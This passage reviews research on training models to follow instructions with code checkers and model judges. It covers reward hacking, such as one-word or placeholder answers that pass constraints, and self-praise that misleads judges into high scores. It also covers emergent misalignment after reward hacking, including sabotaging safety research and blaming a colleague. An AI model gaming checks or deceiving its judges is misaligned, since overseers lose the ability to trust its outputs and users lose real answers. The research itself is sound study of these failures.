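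Code could do most of this checking if the response's layout were regular enough to parse. The response failed only one criterion, a formatting rule, which is better suited to a code checker than to a judge. With equal weights, the response would score 6/7, or 0.86, under the weighted average, but 0 under RIFL's all-or-nothing reward.

No criterion covers whether the times are true, so a response with invented times in the right order would pass. He et al. avoided prompts that also tested factual accuracy so that the benchmark would measure only instruction following.

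#### Results

The policy was Llama 4 Maverick too. Experts wrote the training prompts, the generator wrote the rubrics, and He and colleagues added two criteria to each rubric to stop responses from misleading the judge. The share of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, and the score on MultiChallenge, another benchmark of long conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3. The IFEval score went from 89.9 to 90.0, but the starting model had little room to improve there.

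*LIFT* found the opposite pattern. Training a smaller model with checkers raised its IFEval and IFBench scores and slightly lowered its AdvancedIF score. The starting models differ too much to compare the results directly, but in both cases the gains were largest on constraints like the ones the reward covered.

He and colleagues scored AdvancedIF with o3-mini, which was not the judge used to train the policy, so the gains cannot come only from quirks of the training judge. But o3-mini agreed with the experts no better than the training judge did, and the two may make some of the same mistakes.

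They also tried two other rewards: the fraction of criteria met, and a hybrid that averages this fraction with the all-or-nothing reward.

| Reward | Single message | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 (printed as 55.7) |

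The paper ranks the hybrid second, based on a printed average of 55.7. But the hybrid's three scores average 52.8, and 55.7 is also its score for single messages, so the printed average may be a copying error. If the three scores are right, the hybrid came last, so its ranking above the fraction is unreliable.

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average either way. However, AdvancedIF counts only complete successes, so this reward trained the policy on what the benchmark measures. It may also have worked because the starting model already met every criterion on about half of the benchmark's prompts, so groups without a single pass were probably less common than they would be with a weaker model. The fractional reward gave the best score on instructions from earlier turns, by eight points, but left the model well below its starting point on single messages. Because these results are so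 oddly mixed, the table is weak evidence for any general rule about partial credit.

### Replacing the checker with a judge

RIFL doesn't show how much a training run loses by relying on a judge, because no exact check exists for many of its criteria. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, measured the loss by using a judge where code would have worked. They trained Cohere's Command R7B on 56,339 prompts with IFEval-style constraints. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight questions. A judge answered each question yes or no, and the reward was the fraction of yes answers. They call this method Soft-RLVR, and it used no rule-based reward.

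Training with gpt-oss-20b as the judge raised Command R7B's IFEval score from 73.9 to 84.2, and using the larger gpt-oss-120b raised it to 85.0. Training on the same prompts with rule-based checks instead raised it to 88.9. Training with a judge gave about 70% of the improvement from rule-based checks.

Shorter runs separated the errors of the checklist from those of the judge. In these runs, rule-based checks gave a score of 87.2.

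| Checklist | IFEval with gpt-oss-20b as judge | IFEval with gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Command R7B | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The prompt's true constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

With the larger judge and the true constraints, the score was only 0.6 points below the rule-based run. Replacing the true constraints with DeepSeek-R1's checklist lowered the score by another 2.6 points. So checklist errors caused more of the loss than the judge's errors did, even though every constraint was in the prompt and belonged to one of 25 known types.

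A weak judge can cancel the benefit of a good checklist. When the original Command R7B judged responses using DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the trained model scored 73.8 on IFEval, no better than before training. When the same model was both judge and policy, and training updated both at once, the score fell to 55.1 within 400 steps because training could raise the reward just by making the judge answer yes more often. Dash and colleagues countered this by also training the judge on labelled examples and penalising yes answers on failing responses. Their best self-judging version reached 77.0 after 100 steps.

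#### Many small verdicts or one large one

Dash and colleagues also tried a single yes or no on the whole response. The checklist did better than this with the smaller judge (84.2 to 80.8) and slightly worse with the larger one (85.0 to 85.6). They explain this as a trade-off. Averaging several verdicts cancels out some of the judge's errors (the variance of the average of K independent verdicts is at most 1/(4K)), but it also gives credit to responses that fail.

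Their measurements of the smaller judge show where each method works better. If only full compliance counts, a failing response should score 0. When judging whole responses, this judge passed about 34% of the failing ones, so its mean squared error on them was 0.34. When judging single criteria, it passed 87% of those that the response met and 28% of those that it didn't. A response that meets two of seven criteria would then score 0.45 on average from the checklist, with a mean squared error of at most 0.24. A response that meets six of seven, like the one about the Ozarks, would score 0.79 on average, with an error of at least 0.62. By this standard, the checklist is more accurate than judging the whole response when the response is poor, but less accurate when it is a near miss. A user who would be happy with a near miss might prefer the checklist anyway.

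The single verdict also looks less accurate than it is, because the judge may consider things that the rules don't cover. Dash and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for two science fiction books and a closing phrase. A response listing *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the rule-based check. A judge might fail it on the grounds that both are closer to political fiction, which would count as a judge error in the statistics.

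### How often judges are wrong

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 3,486 single criteria from AdvancedIF and other benchmarks. They had four strong models apply each complete rubric and threw out every criterion on which all four agreed, so the test contains only disputed cases. A criterion went into the easy subset if the four models agreed after looking at it on its own. Otherwise, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the arguments, and the criterion went into the hard subset if those two agreed. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the response met and on those it didn't, so guessing gives 50%.

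GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 84.4% on the easy subset and 56.0% on the hard one. Among models from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard subset, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had helped decide the answers used for scoring. Two people who labelled 160 criteria sampled from both subsets agreed with those answers 85% of the time, so the test is of little use for ranking judges near the top.

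The judging procedure matters as well as the model. In a further test on a sample from both subsets, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it considered one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it considered the whole checklist at once, writing out its reasoning in both cases. RIFL's prompt gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for all the answers together. Asking about each criterion separately takes more calls. For a single prompt with 16 responses and seven criteria, it takes 112. Xie and colleagues developed a faster method that trains a small classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model instead of having the model write out its verdicts. On science questions, a policy trained with this judge reached a rubric score of 0.643. An ordinary judge with eight billion parameters took 10.7 times as long, and the policy trained with it scored 0.594.

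Judges are also much better at confirming compliance than at catching violations. Wen and colleagues calculated separate F1 scores for the two. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 on compliance and 0.681 on violations, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.882 and 0.496, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.801 and 0.151. The high compliance scores partly reflect how common compliance is in this benchmark. Responses met 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge that always answered yes would score about 0.85 on compliance and 0 on violations. When a judge misses a violation during training, the policy earns the same reward as it would for complying.

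Judges make some of their errors on things that code checks well. In the test by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4o judged the order of items correctly only 61% of the time, and all four judges had trouble with formatting. They also had trouble deciding whether a response stayed in a given role, which is often unclear. When Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, they disagreed with it mostly about completeness, specificity and clarity.

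### Same rubric, different judge

Judges differ systematically, so the choice between them matters more over a long training run than it would if they were merely noisy. Pan and colleagues had three models apply the same checklists to the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.1 scored them at 55% and GPT-4o at 80%. Judging one criterion at a time, with reasoning, narrowed the range to 62–74%. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that two judges agreed 78.5% of the time on single criteria for research reports.

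Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested how such differences affect the trained model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges, keeping the rubrics the same. After training on medical questions, the models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the highest and lowest of the trained models' scores was about half the largest gain from training. After training on science questions, the models scored between 0.345 and 0.406 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. No judge was best at everything, and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced nearly the best model in medicine but the worst in science. These experiments didn't involve instruction following, but the training method is the same.

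Averaging the scores of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, did not solve the problem. It led to a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the scores that each judge produced alone. Liu and colleagues did better by ignoring responses on which the two judges strongly disagreed. They set the reward for such a response to the group's mean, which makes its advantage zero. This removed about 5% of the responses and raised the score to 0.347. They reached 0.364 by using a different pair of judges and giving more weight to the more confident one. The same approach scored 0.412 on GPQA Diamond, too close to the best single judge's 0.406 to count as an improvement.

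### What a rubric omits

A better judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone. When it saw sample responses before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. Differences between real responses show what can go wrong in ways that are often not apparent from the prompt.

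*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports a similar advantage for checklists based on how sample responses fail. In a manual comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred these checklists 56% of the time and those written from the prompt alone 38% of the time. They also added one requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly and match the tone to the context.

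Sample responses still can't show what a particular user wants, and some methods exclude unstated wishes on purpose. Dash and colleagues told their checklist writer to leave out anything that wasn't absolutely essential to a correct response, even if it would probably make the response better. They list "Is the response engaging?" as an example of a spurious question. Leaving these out makes sense for a reward meant to measure compliance, because a judge that applied its own preferences could mark down a response that did exactly what the user asked.

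A checklist written this way for the parent's prompt would cover the three sentences, the word "scatter" and a correct explanation of why the sky is blue. The response about the inverse fourth power of the wavelength passes every item. A language model could easily recognise that this response is too hard for a six-year-old, but the prompt doesn't mention the child's age.

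## Meeting the constraint without answering the request

The response about the inverse fourth power at least explains why the sky is blue. If the reward consists only of code checks, a response can earn it without answering the question. Some policies trained on such rewards stop answering the question and still get the full reward.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of what this training can produce. The prompt is a math problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more a day for each yuan cut from the price. The task is to find the price cut that maximizes daily profit. The answer is 19.6 yuan. The prompt also sets four constraints: use the word "interview" at least five times, write at least 972 words, include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. The response never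 attempts the problem and only repeats those five words in bold, which meets all four constraints if it goes on long enough.

In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) collected similar responses while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their simplest example is a prompt for a blog title in double angle brackets, with `<<title>>` as the template. The checker looks only for text between matching brackets, so a model can pass by copying the template unchanged. When a prompt asked for a title for a passage about local government in Washington, D.C., their trained model returned the unfilled placeholder in capitals, surrounded by repetitions of "section of the text". Another prompt asked whether a restaurant review was negative or positive. The answer had to be in capitals, with at least two italicised parts and fewer than three uses of the letter y. The model wrote "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF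 TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with three of the phrases in italics. This response meets all three constraints but doesn't say whether the review was negative or positive.

Released models do this too. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request on its own, and it wrote a proper explanation, which three judging models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. After they added a constraint to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which IFBench counts as a success despite its rating of 2.00.

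### What the checkers leave out

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term in the reward, which they find with Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. The aim is a response that is probable given both the request and the constraints, and Bayes' rule gives that probability as

p(y|x,c) = p(c|y,x) · p(y|x) / p(c|x)

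The denominator doesn't contain y, so it is the same for every response and can't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms turns the rest into a sum:

log p(y|x,c) = log p(c|y,x) + log p(y|x) + a constant

The constraint term, log p(c|y,x), is high when the response meets the constraints. The request term, log p(y|x), is high when the response is likely given the request alone. A checker reward is a practical substitute for the constraint term, but it includes nothing that corresponds to the request term.

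In the DeepSeek example, a real explanation that happened to contain exactly five numbers would have the same constraint term as "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The request term should distinguish them, because a row of digits is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation.

One can estimate the request term by removing the constraints from the prompt and calculating the probability that the starting model assigns to a response. Yoon and colleagues did this for responses from Qwen3-1.7B before and after IF-RLVR. The average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the starting model assigned a typical token a probability of about 22% in the responses from before training and about 0.3% in those from after.

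Averaging over tokens departs from the equation because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token, so a one-word reply can be more probable in total than a full explanation. Likelihood is also only a rough proxy for answer quality. When Yoon and colleagues added it directly to the reward, the policy learned to write long, repetitive text, which is highly predictable but no more useful. The decomposition explains well why the checkers don't penalise an empty answer, but it doesn't provide a ready-made measure of answer quality.

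### Before and after training

The best evidence that checker rewards cause the problem comes from testing the same model before and after training. Yoon and colleagues did this in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and Tülu-3-8B-DPO. They trained the model in each setting with GRPO on 95,373 prompts carrying one to five constraints, then tested it on IFBench. Checkers scored constraint satisfaction, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality (how well the response answered the request) from 1 to 10.

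| | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction, average of five settings (0–100) | 26.98 | 44.93 |
| Response quality, average of five settings (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 |
| Constraint satisfaction, Qwen3-1.7B | 22.22 | 41.44 |
| Response quality, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Response length, Qwen3-1.7B (tokens) | 485 | 152 |

Quality fell in all five settings. Constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the starting models, showed the largest gains in satisfaction and the largest losses in quality. Responses to these prompts also became much shorter. This makes sense because many constraints are easier to satisfy in a short response. Each extra sentence is another chance to repeat a word too often or omit the emoji at the end. When the policy samples responses of different lengths, the short ones will pass more often, and GRPO will reinforce them.

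The averages could combine real improvements with empty answers, so Yoon and colleagues also sorted the prompts by whether each model passed before and after training. On prompts that moved from fail to pass, which all count as improvements on IFBench, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. On prompts that the model passed both times, quality still fell by 1.26 points, although the constraint score could not rise any further.

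One prompt of this second kind asks what a piece of Python code does and forbids repeating any word more than five times. The starting model explained the code in three sentences and passed, with a quality rating of 7. After IF-RLVR, the model's entire response was "config", which also passed but was rated 1. Another prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The starting model gave the definitions but omitted the markers, while the trained model listed the four names with markers and defined none of them.

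Benchmarks with more specific criteria give similar results, which suggests that the rating may not be only a matter of one judge's taste. AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench score responses against lists of requirements. Across the five settings and nine measures from these benchmarks, the models trained with IF-RLVR beat their starting points in only 14 of 45 comparisons. ComplexBench scores the usefulness and accuracy of an answer separately from its format. For Tülu 3, usefulness fell from 58.9 to 50.0, while format rose from 51.4 to 55.4.

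#### Damage to ordinary prompts

The loss also appears on prompts without constraints. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model to compare responses to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the same Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after IF-RLVR. They describe this as slight harm, which seems to understate a loss of more than a third. Scores on tests with definite answers fell much less, from 84.3 to 83.2 on grade-school mathematics and from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. So the model seems to have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at writing answers that a judge prefers.

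GPT-4.1 also rated responses to the IFEval and IFBench prompts, but it was shown the prompts without their constraints. On both benchmarks, it rated the starting model's responses higher, while the trained model's responses scored higher with the checkers.

Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern at the scale of a full model release, in three pairs of public OLMo 3 checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint in each pair was trained on preferences, and the later one was also trained with verifiable rewards. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint had higher constraint satisfaction but lower response quality. This is weaker evidence than their own training runs, because the last stage of OLMo 3's training also covered other tasks, any of which could have changed how the model writes.

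#### Changing the checker

If an incomplete check causes the shortcut, a more complete one should remove it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tests this on logic puzzles rather than instruction following. The model has to find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the usual checker confirms only that the output gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, tended to list each train's direction, which passes the check without stating a rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, did not do this.

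The paper then reports training runs that used different checkers. The usual checker produced the shortcut, while a stricter one, which required the same output to also be correct for a logically equivalent version of the puzzle, eliminated it. This clearly shows that the checker caused the shortcut, but the comparison depends on being able to write the stricter check. A program can generate equivalent versions of a puzzle, but not of an explanation of some Python code.

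#### Why the KL penalty doesn't solve it

The KL penalty can protect answer quality by keeping the model close to the starting model, which does answer requests. Yoon and colleagues tried seven values of the penalty's weight, β, with Qwen3-1.7B, and higher values did protect quality. At β = 0.05, quality stayed at its starting score of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. The penalty had preserved the answers mostly by preventing the model from learning the constraints. Guo and colleagues also saw frequent hacking with a KL penalty, though they tested fewer settings.

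### Trap prompts and the hack rate

Quality ratings show that answers got worse without showing why. Guo and colleagues built a more direct test for hacking, a set of prompts they call trip wires. Each contains a template or requirement that invites a known shortcut, and comes with patterns that detect whether the model took it. They look for four kinds of shortcut:

- copying a placeholder such as `<<title>>` or "[name]"
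- filling a list with dummy entries
- reaching a required count by repetition, such as "p p p"
- copying section markers without writing the sections

The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the response matches at least one of the patterns:

hack rate = (trap prompts with at least one match) / (all trap prompts)

The results never enter the reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to avoid the patterns.

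When rule-based scripts provided the only reward, the hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct peaked at 65.7% during training. Adding criteria scored by a model lowered the rate slightly, and adding IntentCheck, a judge that decides whether the response fulfils the instruction's purpose, lowered it much more. A run without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval while hacking at a high rate, so a developer watching only the benchmark would have thought training was going well.

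The 65.7% rate is the peak of one configuration on prompts that invite hacking, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would return an empty template to an ordinary user. Pattern matching also misses any shortcut that nobody listed. For example, the one-word reply "config" would probably count as honest because it copies no placeholder and repeats nothing. The rate is most useful for comparing training methods on the same prompts.

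### The blind spot in IFBench scores

An empty answer can pass IFBench, so a high score may mean that a model follows instructions well or that it neglects the request. Yoon and colleagues checked which was more common among leading models by measuring response quality alongside the usual score. They averaged ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result doesn't depend on one company's judge.

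Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. Every model tested on the same requests without the constraints did well, so weaker general ability doesn't explain this. Adding the constraints lowered the response quality of all these models, and those with the highest IFBench scores lost the most.

This matters because readers usually see only the constraint score. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis and several companies' technical reports have used it as their only measure of instruction following. A low score is also ambiguous. A model that writes a good tiramisu recipe but repeats the word "mascarpone" fails a constraint against repeated words, and so does a model that cannot write a recipe at all.

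The comparison doesn't establish that checker rewards made the high scorers worse, because the models come from different companies and differ in size, training data and much else. Yoon and colleagues note that models whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following, such as DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, tend to combine high constraint satisfaction with low quality. This pattern fits their training experiments, but without those experiments it would only be suggestive.

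Pyatkin and colleagues had earlier compared how four existing models responded to IFBench. The relationship between meeting the constraint and the judge's rating was most positive for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Models evidently differ in what they give up when a constraint is hard, and the benchmark score doesn't show this difference.

### Do the constraints force the loss?

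A defender of IF-RLVR could reply that the constraints are at fault. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and nobody can write a good summary that way. A model that follows the constraint will produce something strange, and it should, because the user asked for it. The flower-shop prompt is not much better. Its problem takes a few lines to solve, so a 972-word solution containing "shoulder" and five uses of "interview" would be bad even if the arithmetic were right.

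The researchers' measure of quality strengthens this objection. Their judges rated each response as an answer to the request, on criteria that included depth and creativity. A summary written in alphabetical order, as the user wanted, would get a low rating because of that order, while a normal summary that ignored the constraint would get a high one.

This problem most weakens the comparison of frontier models. If some prompts force a choice between the request and the constraint, models that follow the constraint will have higher constraint scores and lower quality ratings. The negative relationship will then appear even if no model is gaming the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues checked the prompts in IFBench by hand to avoid cases where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint. But a constraint can pass that check and still make a good answer much harder to write.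 The fall of 2.05 points on prompts that moved from fail to pass has the same weakness, because the earlier answers ignored the constraint and so were easier to write well.

Other results are hard to explain this way. An explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers, and a list of musical forms can include definitions whatever the bullet points look like. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on the prompts that a model passed both before and after training. The starting model had already met the constraint with better answers on those prompts, so the constraint can't have forced that loss. It also can't explain the fall on AlpacaEval, where the prompts had no attached constraint.

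CALIF, a method from Yoon and colleagues, trains the same models on the same prompts but adds a reward bonus based on the request term. Models trained this way lost only 0.28 points of quality on prompts that moved from fail to pass. They also learned fewer of the constraints, averaging 34.64 against 44.93 for IF-RLVR, so some of the difference in quality may come from leaving the hardest prompts unsolved.

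The objection therefore accounts for part of the measured loss, probably a larger part on the most artificial constraints. The rest occurs because the model habitually answers less fully than the constraint allows.

### Does gaming harmless checks lead to worse conduct?

A user who gets "config" instead of an explanation is annoyed but not in danger. It would be more serious if a policy that learns to exploit harmless checks also became more willing to deceive people or do harm. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Two papers from 2025 found signs of this after reward hacking, using training that resembled IF-RLVR in different respects.

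Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) built *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of harmless tasks whose prompts include a flawed method for grading the answer. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes one task in which the model is asked for a thank-you note, which is scored by counting phrases like "grateful". Some models trained on examples of an assistant exploiting such flaws also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading.

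The thank-you note could almost be an IF-RLVR prompt, but Taylor and colleagues trained their models to imitate demonstrations of finished hacks. An IF-RLVR policy discovers its own shortcuts, and only those that raise its reward survive. The prompts in *School of Reward Hacks* also point out the flaw that the assistant then exploits, whereas an IF-RLVR prompt states the constraint without mentioning that nothing else counts.

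In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, as IF-RLVR does, to train models on programming problems from Anthropic's own training. A model could pass the tests without solving the problems. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to hack went on to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. These models had learned about the hacks beforehand, from either the prompt or synthetic documents, whereas an IF-RLVR policy isn't told about hacks in advance.

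#### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems after altering the tests so that correct solutions would fail. The system prompt hinted at the available hacks, such as ending the program before any test could run. Misalignment rose at about the point in training when the model began to hack, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. This makes hacking a more likely cause than reinforcement learning in general.

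Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. In most runs, the models learned to hack, but the wider misconduct varied from model to model and appeared mainly in one or two tests. In one of these, a trading assistant can gain influence by inventing a violation and blaming it on a colleague. One version of Olmo 3 7B did so in 65% of trials, yet it gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of open-ended questions. When results are this uneven, their average is a poor guide to how the model would behave in general.

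Another difference is that the model had to cheat to get the reward in Jose and Stastny's programming tasks, because a correct program failed the altered tests. In IF-RLVR, an honest response can usually get as much reward as an empty one.

#### Whether the model has reason to think it is cheating

How the training prompt describes reward hacking may affect a model's misalignment as much as the hacking itself. Jose and Stastny repeated their training with a system prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable in this case. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported the same effect, while Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

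The positive results may mean that misconduct spreads when a model learns the hack as cheating, but not when it learns it as a permitted way to do the task. If so, IF-RLVR should be less dangerous than the training in the programming experiments, because a prompt that limits word repetition doesn't forbid a one-word answer or suggest that giving one is dishonest. But this is an inference from programming tasks, since none of these experiments trained a model on instruction-following constraints.

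Khursheed and colleagues measured how much hacking carries over between code and text. They trained gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks that it could hack, and its hack rate on one set of new programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. Its hack rate on the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks* rose only slightly, but the model already hacked those tasks often before training, so the rate had less room to rise.

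## Pleasing the judge without following the instruction

If an essay includes a note saying that it avoids the letter j, it fails its checker, because the checker searches the note along with the rest of the text and finds a j. A judge may treat the same note as evidence that the response complied.

A judge model receives the prompt, the rubric and the response as one text, then continues that text with its verdict. Anything in the response can therefore affect the verdict, including sentences about the response itself. Suppose a policy answers the sky prompt in five sentences, and the last one is "This explains the sky in exactly three sentences." The function `sentence_count` still returns a fail, but a judge that doesn't count carefully may return a pass.

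### Responses that praise themselves

He and colleagues encountered this problem early in their work on RIFL, Meta's method of training on rubrics. The policy began to insert claims such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge gave these responses undeserved high rewards. The researchers trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which made it harder to mislead, and added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluation, and it must be complete, so that the last sentence isn't cut off. They say that the added criteria fully solved the problem.

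The paper's evidence is a few sample responses, with no count of how often the problem occurred before or after. One prompt asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the two criteria wrote five jokes. The policy trained without them followed nearly every joke with a note on which requirements it met, then revised and repeated the whole set.

Another example compares the two judges on a dragon-themed birthday party invitation that may use only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge rewrote the invitation several times and added a muddled account of its exclamation marks. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote one tidy invitation, but used ten exclamation marks. Training with the improved judge eliminated the self-evaluation in this example, but the policy still broke the constraint, which a line of code could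 have checked.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how common self-praise can become. They trained models on science questions with a rubric and a judge. In one run, the model first imitated answers by a larger model that could see the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for mentions of the rubric or assurances about their own correctness, structure or length. In one flagged response, the model was supposed to derive a formula in statistical physics but instead described such a derivation and declared that the response met the rubric, and the judge gave it a perfect score.

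The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone. The run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

A second run used the same kind of reward, but only 1.7% of its responses were flagged, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Before reinforcement learning, this model was trained to match the larger model's next-word probabilities on responses it had written itself. So the judge's weakness didn't by itself determine what the model learned. The first model may have picked up the habit of talking about the rubric from answers written with the rubric in view, a habit that reinforcement learning then strengthened.

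#### A bias planted on purpose

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response, such as self-praise, and 0 if it doesn't. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and tested it on IFBench and on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares responses with those of another model.

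| Training | IFBench (scored by code) | Arena-Hard (scored by a judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| With a bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| With a bonus for a certain format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model rewarded for self-praise scored worst on IFBench and best, by a small margin, on Arena-Hard. The researchers suspect that its new habits happened to suit Arena-Hard's judge. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed the model's poor performance on IFBench.

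Self-praise also took a long time to appear. The policy began to exploit the bonus for certain words after about 116 steps, but began to exploit the one for self-praise only after about 478, so a 400-step test run would have missed it. Difficulty doesn't explain the delay, since the untrained model produced self-praise 95% of the time when asked. But in the first 60 steps, the odds that a response contained self-praise were only about half as high among successful responses as among unsuccessful ones, so the ordinary part of the reward initially discouraged it.

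These results show that a policy trained to follow instructions can learn to exploit a judge's preference for self-praise without any hint in the prompt, and that doing so can leave it worse at following instructions than before training. The bonus was artificial, so the results don't show how strongly an ordinary judge favours self-praise.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to mislead if it reasons before giving a score. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and treated its scores as correct. It rated responses from 0 to 9, giving priority to how precisely they carried out the user's instruction.

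The researchers used about 164,000 of these ratings to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Judges without reasoning, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. Judges with reasoning had up to eight billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and then went through GRPO with the reward

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the reference judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's. A judge that was off by three points still earned 0.89, while an invalid score earned −1.

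The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. Since the policies never trained on the reference judge's scores, a policy whose training judge score rose while its reference judge score fell would suggest that it was exploiting its training judge.

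With every judge that didn't reason, policies learned to please the judge without following the instruction. Most ended up with a perfect 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed the drop. Liu and colleagues tried four weights for the KL penalty, up to 0.1, and none prevented it.

Policies trained with the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning judges learned to get high scores by writing text that misled the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. They scored high with both the training judge and the reference judge, so reasoning appeared to have solved the problem. The reference scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, and the researchers found that the misleading text was the cause when they read the responses. The Llama policy wrote such text consistently in the 100 or so examples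 they inspected.

The same responses also misled a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put an eight-billion-parameter model ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, and the two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts.

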